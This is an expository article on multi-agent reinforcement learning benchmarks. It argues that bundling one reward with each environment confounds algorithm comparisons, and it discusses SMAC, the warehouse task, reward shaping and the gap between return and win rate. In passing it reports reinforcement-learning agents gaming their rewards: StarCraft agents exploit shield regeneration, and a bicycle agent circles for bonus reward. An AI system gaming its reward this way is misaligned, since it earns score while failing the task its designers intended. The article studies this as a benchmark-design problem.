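# Environment and reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks: why published comparisons mix them and how to separate them

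## What a multi-agent benchmark contains and what its score measures

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every step, each agent chooses an action, and their combined actions change the environment. Each agent then receives a number called a reward and tries to maximize its total over time. The agents may be soldiers in a simulated battle, robots in a warehouse or players of a card game. To find out which learning algorithms work best, researchers compare their scores on benchmarks, which are public collections of tasks.

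Each task combines a simulator, which computes what happens next, with a rule that converts events into reward. Most benchmarks supply one default reward rule per simulator and give the pair a single name, so a score applies to the two together, which makes some results hard to interpret.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. Two of them were QMIX, which learns to estimate the value of the whole team's joint action, and IPPO, in which every agent learns separately. On MMM2, a battle in the video game StarCraft II, QMIX reached a return (the reward summed over an episode) of 18.40 and IPPO reached 11.37. On Tiny 4p, where four robots fetch shelves in a small warehouse, IPPO reached 31.82 and QMIX reached 0.30. IPPO had ten times as many training steps as QMIX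 on both tasks, so the extra training alone does not explain why the order flipped.

The warehouse differs from the battle in both its layout and rules and its reward. The robots see only the squares next to them and can get stuck in narrow passages. They earn nothing until one of them delivers a requested shelf, while the soldiers earn something for every bit of damage. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the results mostly to the reward, concluding that methods like QMIX need "sufficiently dense rewards", meaning rewards for intermediate events and not only for rare ones. They may well be right, but they ran no warehouse with frequent rewards and no battle with rare ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the warehouse. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) also divides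 its tests this way, using one benchmark for dense rewards and two different ones for sparse rewards.

### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov game. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version for agents that see only part of the world. Its components are:

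- a set of agents $i = 1, \dots, N$;
- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent a set of actions $A^i$, with one action from every agent making up the joint action $a$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action;
- for each agent a set of possible observations, and a function that gives their probabilities;
- for each agent a reward function $R^i(s, a, s')$.

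A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of agent $i$ over an episode of $T$ steps is then

$$G^i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r^i_t ,$$

and each agent looks for the policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) that maximises its expected return, given the policies of the others. A working program also needs starting states and a termination rule, which this list leaves out.

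The *environment* consists of the agents, states, actions, transition function, observations, starting states and termination rule, but not the reward functions. The *reward specification* is the exact rule that turns events into numbers for each agent, including its weights, its scaling and any sharing between agents. A *bundled task* is one environment distributed with one default reward specification under one name. The discount factor belongs to neither the environment nor the reward specification. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the training settings, at 0.99 for every experiment.

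MARL papers often use "environment" more loosely, for the whole bundle, including the reward. For example, Papoudakis and colleagues list reward sparsity as a property of each environment, alongside observability and the number of agents. In the formal model, it is a property of the reward function $R$. Suppose the warehouse task is edited so that a robot earns a tenth of a point for picking up a requested shelf. The robots still move as before, so $P$ is the same and only $R$ has changed. Yet learning might become far easier, and the best policy might also change if robots could earn this reward repeatedly by picking up the same shelf.

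Most widely used benchmarks are cooperative, and researchers model them as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), a special case of the Markov game. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Moalla and colleagues, 2022) defines a Dec-POMDP as a tuple $(n, S, A, T, \mathbb{O}, O, R, \gamma)$: the number of agents, the states, the actions, the transition function (here $T$), the joint observations, the function that generates them, the reward and the discount. Each agent has to act on its own history of observations and actions, but the single $R$ means that all agents receive the same reward, whereas a general Markov game allows individual rewards. Choosing a Dec-POMDP therefore already settles one part of the reward specification, whether the agents share a reward.

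### Why the reward comes with the simulator

In software the two halves arrive through one function call. Gym, the interface that became standard for single-agent reinforcement learning, has a function `step` that accepts an action and returns the consequences. The warehouse code of Papoudakis and colleagues follows it:

```
next_obs, reward, done, info = env.step(actions)
```

The environment returns the next observations and the rewards together, with flags for the end of the episode. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), a general library for MARL, kept this format. Task names also encourage users to treat the reward as part of the environment. A user who requests `rware-tiny-2ag-v1` specifies the warehouse size and the number of robots, and can add a suffix to change how many shelves are requested at once. The name has no field for the reward, so the user gets the default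 without choosing it.

Inside `step`, the lines that move things and the lines that compute rewards can be hard to separate. Terry and colleagues describe a game called *pursuit*, in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders and each pursuer that contributes to a capture earns 5 points. The program moved the pursuers, then moved the evaders at random, and only then checked for captures, so a surrounded evader could escape before any pursuer was rewarded. Swapping two lines of code raised the expected reward of a learned policy by up to 22%. One could describe that edit as a change to either the dynamics or the reward, and the interface doesn't show which.

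Benchmarks have good reasons to bundle a reward with the environment. A simulator without a reward is not yet a reinforcement learning task, because it doesn't define better or worse behaviour, and two laboratories that wrote their own rewards would be working on two problems. Samvelyan and colleagues built their benchmark because most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, which made real progress hard to measure. Bundling is also convenient. When Terry and colleagues surveyed the software, 669 installable packages depended on Gym, while MARL, which had no standard interface, had only five learning libraries with large user bases. A fixed reward also helps researchers check reimplementations. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, verified their fast reimplementation of one benchmark by running random policies for 1,000 episodes and confirming that observations and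 rewards matched the original to within 0.0001 at every step.

A benchmark's designers may fix the reward less firmly than the environment. Samvelyan and colleagues' evaluation rules forbid changes to the observations, actions, game mechanics, map files, opponent difficulty and episode limits, but don't mention the reward. Elsewhere in the paper, they encourage everyone to keep the default reward so that comparisons are fair, and then point out the flags that change it.

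### The benchmarks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small battles from StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The default reward is dense and combines damage, kills and victory. Ellis and colleagues showed that on many of these maps, a policy given only the time step and the agent's ID number can win a good share of its games, because the battles hardly vary from one episode to the next. Their successor benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes team compositions and starting positions in every episode.

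SMAX, by Rutherford and colleagues, imitates SMAC without using the StarCraft engine. It represents units as discs in a plane and runs on graphics processors. Training on it can be thousands of times faster than on SMAC. Its dynamics, scripted opponent and reward weighting all differ from SMAC's, so results on one do not carry over directly to the other.

In the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), particles move among landmarks on a plane. In its Spread task, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The reward is fully dense because at every step the agents lose points in proportion to the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent, and they lose more for collisions.

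Level-Based Foraging (LBF) and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) are grid worlds with sparse rewards. In LBF, agents and food items have levels. A group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's, and agents earn reward only for successful pickups. In RWARE, a robot earns one point for bringing a requested shelf to the goal, and must then find an empty place for that shelf before it can fetch another. Papoudakis and colleagues note that a larger grid with fewer requests makes the reward much sparser. The rule is still one point per delivery, so how often agents receive a reward depends on the environment as well as the reward specification.

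In Overcooked, a benchmark named after a video game, two cooks put onions in a pot, cook soup and serve it for a shared reward. Researchers often use this benchmark to study cooperation between people and AI. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The team must play cards in a set order while exchanging a limited number of hints.

### The algorithms

Comparisons on these tasks often include three families of algorithms. In *independent learning*, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats its teammates as part of the world. In independent Q-learning (IQL), for example, each agent learns its own Q-values, which estimate the expected return after an action.

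*Value decomposition* methods learn one Q-value for the whole team and build it from individual ones. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) add the individual values: $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network whose weights cannot be negative, so $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one agent's $Q_i$ rises. If each agent then picks the action with its highest $Q_i$, their joint action also has the highest $Q_{tot}$.

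The third family uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. IPPO applies PPO to each agent independently, so it also belongs to the first family. MAPPO adds a critic, a network that estimates how good the current situation is and receives the full game state during training.

These designs make assumptions about rewards. QMIX, for example, needs a common reward, so to run it on tasks with individual rewards, Christianos and colleagues had to replace those rewards with their sum. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new method does little better than QMIX on SMACv2. It attributes this to the reward design inherited from SMAC, which produces payoffs close to the monotonic ones QMIX can represent. If so, QMIX's good reputation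 in StarCraft comes partly from SMAC's reward design.

### Return and win rate

A return has no meaning apart from the reward specification behind it. In the results of Papoudakis and colleagues, the best return is about −127 on MPE's Spread, 1.00 on several LBF tasks and 49.42 on RWARE's Tiny 4p. To average across tasks they rescale each one,

$$\frac{G_a - \min G}{\max G - \min G},$$

where $G_a$ is the return of algorithm $a$ and the minimum and maximum run over all algorithms on that task. This removes the units, at the price that an algorithm's score now depends on which others took part.

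An *outcome metric* measures success without using the training reward. In StarCraft, it is usually the win rate, the fraction of games won. Return and outcome are sometimes nearly the same. In RWARE, for example, the undiscounted return, with individual rewards summed, is the number of deliveries. Other environments may have no natural win to count, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) scores MPE, LBF, RWARE, Overcooked and several other games by mean return.

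In SMAC, the training reward differs from the evaluation metric by design. Samvelyan and colleagues state that the goal is to maximise the win rate, and they make it their main evaluation metric, but by default the agents train on a reward that combines damage, kills and victory. Training on one quantity and reporting another remains common. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks methods on SMAC and SMACv2 by win rate, and *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) does the same on SMAX, where the default reward also includes damage.

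Papoudakis and colleagues published both returns and win rates, and their results show how far the two measures can diverge. The table gives the highest return and the highest win rate that each of six algorithms they tested reached on two SMAC maps. MAA2C is related to MAPPO but uses a simpler update.

| Algorithm | MMM2: return | MMM2: win rate | 3s_vs_5z: return | 3s_vs_5z: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
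| IQL | 13.69 | 0.27 | 21.15 | 0.67 |
| IPPO | 11.37 | 0.15 | 19.36 | 0.72 |
| MAA2C | 10.37 | 0.01 | 6.68 | 0.00 |
| MAPPO | 17.78 | 0.73 | 18.17 | 0.41 |
| VDN | 18.49 | 0.89 | 19.03 | 0.62 |
| QMIX | 18.40 | 0.89 | 16.04 | 0.43 |

*Shapley Machine* (2025) explains that SMAC scales its reward so that the maximum return is nominally 20. On MMM2, MAA2C earned more than half of that while winning one game in a hundred. Rutherford and colleagues report that even agents acting at random get a return of about 10 on a map with 27 marines against 30. On 3s_vs_5z, the algorithm with the highest return does not have the highest win rate, although five training runs per algorithm are too few to settle that ordering (the confidence interval on IPPO's win rate is ±0.43).

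IQL's 21.15 is also odd because it exceeds the supposed maximum. The enemies on that map are Zealots, whose shields regenerate. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Mikayel Samvelyan recounts that SMAC agents, which were rewarded for damaging shields as well as health, learned to exploit this regeneration, which raised their reward but made them play poorly. Shield regeneration may well explain the excess here.

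Researchers disagree about whether return or win rate is the better measure. Papoudakis and colleagues prefer return because it is what the algorithms try to maximise. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* argues the same for SMACv2, where its method slightly beats QMIX on return and ties with it on win rate. *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switches to return when agents must handle many team compositions at once, arguing that a high win rate may come from specialising in a few of them. Its method's advantage is also less clear on win rate. *O-MAPL* (2025) calls win rate the more meaningful comparison on both SMAC and SMACv2.

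The choice between return and win rate depends largely on the question. Return is the fair test of how well an algorithm optimises the reward it was given, and it gives partial credit that can distinguish two teams that both lose. Win rate is needed to judge whether agents can win StarCraft battles, and to compare agents trained on different rewards, because their returns are in different units. Reporting both takes very little extra work, and *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) does so for SMAC.

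Win rate also doesn't measure how an algorithm wins. *HLSMAC* (2025) tests 21 algorithms on StarCraft scenarios, each designed around a particular stratagem. One algorithm won 93% of its games in one scenario, but replays showed that it never used the stratagem.

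## Why one reward per environment leaves the cause of a result undetermined

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with transition function $P_1$ and reward $R_1$, and the other with $P_2$ and $R_2$. A paper compares algorithms A and B on both tasks by win rate, so the scores have the same units whichever reward the agents trained on. A's win rate is 15 points higher than B's on $(P_1, R_1)$ and 20 points lower on $(P_2, R_2)$. These numbers are invented, but the reversal resembles the change in ranking between QMIX and IPPO from StarCraft to the warehouse.

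The benchmark has no task that combines $P_1$ with $R_2$, or $P_2$ with $R_1$, so nobody knows how A and B would do on those combinations. The table shows three possible sets of results for them. Each number is A's lead over B.

| | $P_1, R_1$ (published) | $P_2, R_2$ (published) | $P_1, R_2$ (missing) | $P_2, R_1$ (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward matters | +15 | −20 | −20 | +15 |
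| Only the dynamics matter | +15 | −20 | +15 | −20 |
| Only the combination matters | +15 | −20 | +15 | +15 |

If only the reward matters, A leads wherever agents train on $R_1$ and trails wherever they train on $R_2$. If only the dynamics matter, A leads under $P_1$ and trails under $P_2$. In the last row, changing either the reward or the dynamics alone from $(P_1, R_1)$ has no effect, but changing both puts A behind, which statisticians call an interaction. The published columns are the same in every row, so no analysis of them can show which row is true. More training runs would only make the +15 and the −20 more precise.

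A little algebra shows what the published numbers do settle. Let $x$ be A's lead on $(P_1, R_2)$ and $y$ its lead on $(P_2, R_1)$. Averaged over the two transition functions, switching from $R_1$ to $R_2$ changes A's lead by

$$\tfrac12\big[(x - 15) + (-20 - y)\big] = \tfrac12(x - y - 35),$$

and averaged over the two rewards, switching from $P_1$ to $P_2$ changes it by $\tfrac12(y - x - 35)$. These always add up to −35, the gap between the published results, but the missing cells decide how the 35 points divide. The two effects may even have opposite signs. If $x = -40$ and $y = 40$, the new dynamics help A by 22.5 points on average and the new reward costs it 57.5. The size of the interaction, $-5 - x - y$, depends on the missing cells too. In the last row of the table it is −35, and each average effect is −17.5, although neither change does anything to A's lead on $(P_1, R_1)$ by itself.

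Adding more tasks that each come with one reward helps only in part. The 14 SMAC maps share one default reward rule, so comparing maps can reveal effects of the environment. But if no environment appears with two rewards, the effect of the reward remains confounded with every other difference between StarCraft and a warehouse.

### Why several agents make this worse

The effect of the reward is easy to see in a game with a single state, because such a game has almost no dynamics. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, call this a matrix game. Each player picks an action, and the joint action determines every player's payoff. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D).

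| Agent 1, agent 2 | Individual rewards | Sum of both, paid to each |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

With individual rewards, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If each agent instead receives the sum of both rewards, it does better by cooperating, earning 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Rational agents therefore defect in the first version and cooperate in the second, although the states, actions and transition function are the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same payoffs and concludes that anyone who switches from individual to summed rewards must report it as a change to the problem, even if it is good engineering.

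MARL researchers change the reward when they sum individual rewards so that QMIX can run. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Independent learners trained on individual rewards would learn to defect, for a total of 2. QMIX, trained on the sum, would learn to cooperate, for a total of 6 in the original payoffs. QMIX's score in a results table would be three times as high, although the independent learners would also have cooperated if they had been trained on the sum.

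A reward can also affect other agents' learning indirectly. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that when teammates learn, an individual agent sees its own actions lead to next states with changing probabilities, though the true transition function stays the same. If the others' joint policy is $\pi_{-i}$, the probabilities that agent $i$ faces are

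$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

If only agent 2's reward changes, agent 2 learns a different policy. That changes $P_1$ in this formula (the dynamics as agent 1 experiences them), although $P$ and agent 1's own reward stay the same. Changing one agent's reward therefore changes the dynamics for the others, a problem that never arises for a single agent in a fixed environment.

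### Reward changes that keep the solution

Some reward changes are harmless, at least in theory. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. More generally, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves, for tasks that never end, that a positive linear transformation of expected returns preserves every preference between behaviours. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is less safe when agents control how long an episode lasts, because it can reward them for prolonging a battle.

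With several agents, each agent's reward can be multiplied by a different positive number. Multiplying agent 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10 doesn't change either agent's best choice. But if each agent then receives the sum of the payoffs, the multiplier can change those choices. Joint cooperation gives each agent 33, while agent 1 defecting against a cooperator gives each agent 50. Agent 1 now does best to defect and agent 2 to cooperate, whatever the other does. So two laboratories that both use the summed reward may be studying different games if they scaled the individual rewards differently before adding them.

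Adding a bonus for intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, is riskier. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen gives a simple version in which the agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$ point, so an agent that repeats this forever earns more than one that finishes.

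Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. They assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the potentials along Klassen's path rise by 3 per step, moving forward earns 3 extra points and moving back costs 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

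The general argument is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's return from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Devlin and Kudenko apply this to several agents by comparing one agent's policies while holding everyone else's fixed. All that agent's returns from a given start shift by the same constant, so its best responses stay the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, so the equilibria also stay the same, however many agents receive a bonus. Lu and colleagues independently proved this, and also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the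 equilibria for some transition function and reward, though it may still be harmless in a particular environment.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The bonus and the learner must use the same discount factor. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for the bonus and 0.95 for most of its learners, which voids the guarantee, though it reports a negligible effect in its own tests.
- The potential must be zero in terminal states. Otherwise $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains in the sum, and agents have a reason to prefer some endings over others.
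- With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every policy must eventually reach an end state.
- The potential must depend on the state, and not on what other agents do. Garrido-Merchán stresses this, because paying one agent when another does well can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game.
- The original proofs assume a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identified this as a limitation, and later work credits them with extending the result to potentials that change during training.

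Potential-based shaping can change how dense a reward is. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues take a team reward that arrives only at the end of an episode and spread it over time steps and agents. They prove that their method is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so a sparse common reward and a dense individual one can have the same optimal policy.

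Another harmless change is the difference reward, which gives an agent the team's payoff minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken some fixed default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that this keeps the equilibria in which nobody randomises, because the subtracted part does not depend on what the agent chose. In the summed prisoner's dilemma with "defect" as the default, an agent earns 0 for defecting and either 1 or 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is still the better choice. *ARMS* (2026) proves more broadly that, in environments without randomness, the equilibria stay the same if each agent's new reward ranks the possible courses of events in the same order as the old one, given the others' policies.

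### The same solution can be harder to learn

Benchmark scores come from a limited amount of training, so they depend on how easy the reward is to learn from as well as on which policies are optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates two questions about a modified reward: whether its solution also solves the original problem, and whether it is easier to learn from. There are clear theoretical answers to the first question but only limited, case-by-case results on the second.

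Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with a potential-based shaping bonus makes the same updates as one with no bonus whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, which shortens learning if the estimate is good and lengthens it if not. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds when several independent Q-learners share an environment.

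The guess can contain most of the answer. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that an agent can expect from state $s$, and use it as the potential. The expected shaped reward for an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. A learner that looks only one step ahead will now find the optimal policy. Under the original reward it might have needed to plan a hundred steps ahead. A benchmark with the shaped reward could no longer reveal which algorithms are good at long-term planning, even though the environment and the optimal policy are unchanged.

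With several agents, shaping can also change which policies the agents end up learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: take the safe branch, or take the risky one and coordinate on either action.

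Devlin and Kudenko trained independent Q-learners 100 times for each reward. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome in 72% of runs. They always reached it with a potential that favoured coordination, but never with one that favoured failing to coordinate, which left them on the safe branch. These badly shaped agents also settled sooner, after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping. As the theory predicts, none of the agents in these runs settled on failing to coordinate, because that is not an equilibrium. Agents did settle on it when they were given 30 points for reaching the failure state, a bonus that isn't potential-based and outweighs the 10-point penalty.

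In Devlin and Kudenko's study of how to help agents learn, the same learners in the same game succeeded 0%, 72% or 100% of the time depending on the reward, although the equilibria were the same under all three rewards. A rival algorithm that succeeded 80% of the time under every reward would beat these learners under two of them and lose to them under the third. Proving that a new reward preserves the equilibria is therefore not enough to make scores under the old and new rewards comparable.

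Even positive scaling can affect training. Many policy-gradient methods, including common versions of PPO, add a small bonus for acting unpredictably so that agents keep exploring. If the task reward becomes ten times larger and this bonus stays the same, agents have less incentive to explore.

### Is a task simply the pair?

For some purposes, there is no need to separate the environment from the reward, and it is enough to know whether A beats B on a task made up of both. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which discusses benchmark design using a simulated hopping robot, describes an engineer who needs a controller for one particular machine and tunes an algorithm on its simulator. The engineer cares about only one pair of environment and reward, so a ranking on that pair is sufficient.

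The same paper also says that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should do well in other environments with similar objectives. Predicting where a success will carry over requires knowing what produced it. Suppose a practitioner's problem has dynamics like $P_1$ and a reward like $R_2$. B is the better choice by 20 points if only the reward matters, but A is better by 15 if only the dynamics matter. The published results rank both algorithms correctly on both tasks, but the practitioner can't use them to choose between A and B.

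Explaining a result also requires scores for the missing combinations of environment and reward. The existing scores support the claim "QMIX beats IPPO on MMM2" for the one reward tested. "QMIX needs dense rewards" is a causal claim, which predicts what would happen if someone changed the reward and left the environment alone. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, also argue for a second kind of experiment alongside benchmarking, but their reason is that running enough trials for a rigorous benchmark often takes too much computation.

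The objection is weaker still where the training reward is not the real goal, as in SMAC. Replacing SMAC's default reward leaves the goal, the environment and the evaluation metric unchanged, so it is closer to changing a training setting than to posing a new problem.

### Where the boundary is a convention

A more serious objection is that the line between environment and reward is partly arbitrary. Discounting, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, shows this well. Remove the discount, and after each step end the episode with probability $1 - \gamma$. The chance of still playing after $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$, so the expected total reward is

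$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

just as before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, episodes in an otherwise endless task would last 100 steps on average. The optimal policies are the same in both versions, but a preference for early rewards has become a termination rule, which belongs to the environment. Learning may still differ, because random endings add noise.

One can also move the discount into the reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that for any two discount factors between 0 and 1, and any reward used with one, there is another reward that gives the same optimal policies and the same optimal values under the other. For rewards that depend only on the current state, the construction is short. Let $V(s)$ be the optimal value under the original discount, and define the new reward, for a new discount factor $\gamma'$, as

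$$R'(s) = V(s) - \gamma' \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big].$$

Then $V$ is also the optimal value function under $R'$ and $\gamma'$, and the same actions are best. But the expectation over $s'$ uses the transition function, so writing down this equivalent reward requires knowing the environment.

Rewards that depend on past events raise a similar problem. Suppose a warehouse robot should earn a bonus only the first time it picks up each shelf. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ cannot express this unless the state records which shelves it has already picked up. Adding that record changes the state, and so the environment, although every robot and shelf moves as before. In one of their tests, Ng, Harada and Russell had an agent collect numbered flags in order, and they too enlarged the state to record its progress. Bahrpeyma notes that some rewards that seem to change during training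 are fixed functions of an enlarged state like this one.

Whether a reward change is harmless can also depend on the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that changing the reward for an impossible transition affects no return. The same change does affect returns in an environment where that transition is possible. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a shaped reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can be correct for one set of dynamics and wrong for another. This can happen when a designer stores the shaping bonus as a fixed amount for each action, calculated from the state the action originally led to. If the action now leads to a different state, the bonuses no longer cancel.

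Some combinations of environment and reward are missing because they cannot be run as defined. SMAC's reward depends on damage to enemies, for example, and a warehouse has no enemies. Researchers can only carry over a feature of that reward, such as rewarding intermediate progress, and their result then concerns that feature. The environment also combines several design choices. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) reports that popular robot-learning benchmarks come with task-specific choices of reward, action space, state space, early termination and starting states, and that removing these choices lowers performance. Even if a study varies the reward separately, it does not separate the effects of the other choices from one another.

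These examples show that no single division between environment and reward is correct for every purpose, but an experiment needs only one description of the task, chosen in advance and kept the same throughout. If one of the rewards requires a memory of past pickups, researchers can include that memory in every condition, even those whose reward doesn't depend on it. The states, observations and termination rule are then identical across conditions, so any systematic difference in results comes from the reward. That finding is relative to the chosen description.

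### A difficulty that belongs to the pair

Sometimes a task is hard only because of how its environment and reward combine. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks with essential steps that earn no reward. It represents a task as a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are possible transitions. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the starting states to the goal. It has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of its arrows gives more than the base reward, which is usually zero. For a given start and goal, the transition function determines where the bottleneck is, and the reward function determines whether crossing it is rewarded. Either rewarding the crossing or changing the dynamics so that agents can avoid the unrewarded step would remove the zero-incentive property.

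Molinghen and Lenaerts's main test is a grid world with four agents and three coloured laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. Agents earn 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, and a death subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Crossing a beam earns no points. They trained five algorithms, including VDN and QMIX, for 4 million steps, and none learned to complete the task. Two of the five, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to find useful intermediate goals and had beaten VDN and QMIX on SMAC, but here they did no better than VDN.

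Molinghen and Lenaerts then added a potential-based bonus for each agent's first crossing of each beam, and all five algorithms learned to get every agent to the exit. A reader might conclude from the scores under the original reward that none of these algorithms can handle the environment, and from those under the shaped reward that the environment is easy. Neither set of scores would help a user much in choosing among the five.

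The shaped runs also gave each agent a record of how long ago it had crossed each beam, so it could tell which bonuses it had already earned. The description of the unshaped runs on that map mentions no such record, so the observations seem to have changed along with the reward. Giving the unshaped agents the same record would have separated the effects of the two changes. The reward is still the more likely explanation, because a record of crossings doesn't give agents a reason to cross the beams.

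A further test, on a smaller map with two beams, varied only the timing of the bonus. VDN agents received the same bonus either immediately after the crossing or one to four steps later, and they learned better the sooner it arrived. Describing a reward as "dense" or "sparse" leaves out this difference in timing.

As in RWARE, reward density depends on the environment. Molinghen and Lenaerts define it as the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward. In a small maze, 3 of 101 transitions did so, all of them leading to the goal. Disabling up to four of the other transitions raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97 without changing the reward rule. It also made the task harder, as agents moving at random reached the goal less often.

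## Different rewards published under the same benchmark name

Distributing a reward with the SMAC environment has not ensured that everyone trains on the same one. Papers that report SMAC results use at least half a dozen different rewards, several of them all called "sparse", and give conflicting descriptions of what the default reward contains.

The evidence comes from descriptions of rewards in papers, their appendices and software documentation. These descriptions may not match the code, and they are not enough on their own to determine how much a different reward would have changed the results.

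### SMAC's default reward

In the default setting, as Samvelyan and colleagues describe it, the team earns one point for each hit point of damage it deals, 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales these points so that the highest possible return is around 20. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight reimplementation of the benchmark, gives the scaling rule: divide by the enemies' total health and shields plus all available bonuses, then multiply by 20. *UneVEn* (2020), which proposes a learning method for tasks that punish failed attempts to coordinate, explains the reward settings in SMAC's code and adds that the code takes an absolute value. Together, these accounts give the reward at step $t$ as

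$$r_t = \frac{20}{M}\Big(\big|D_t + 10K_t\big| + 200\,W_t\Big), \qquad M = H + 10n + 200 .$$

Here $D_t$ is the drop in the enemies' total health and shields since the previous step, $K_t$ is the number of enemies killed in that step, and $W_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the enemies' total health and shields at the start of the battle, and $n$ is the number of enemies.

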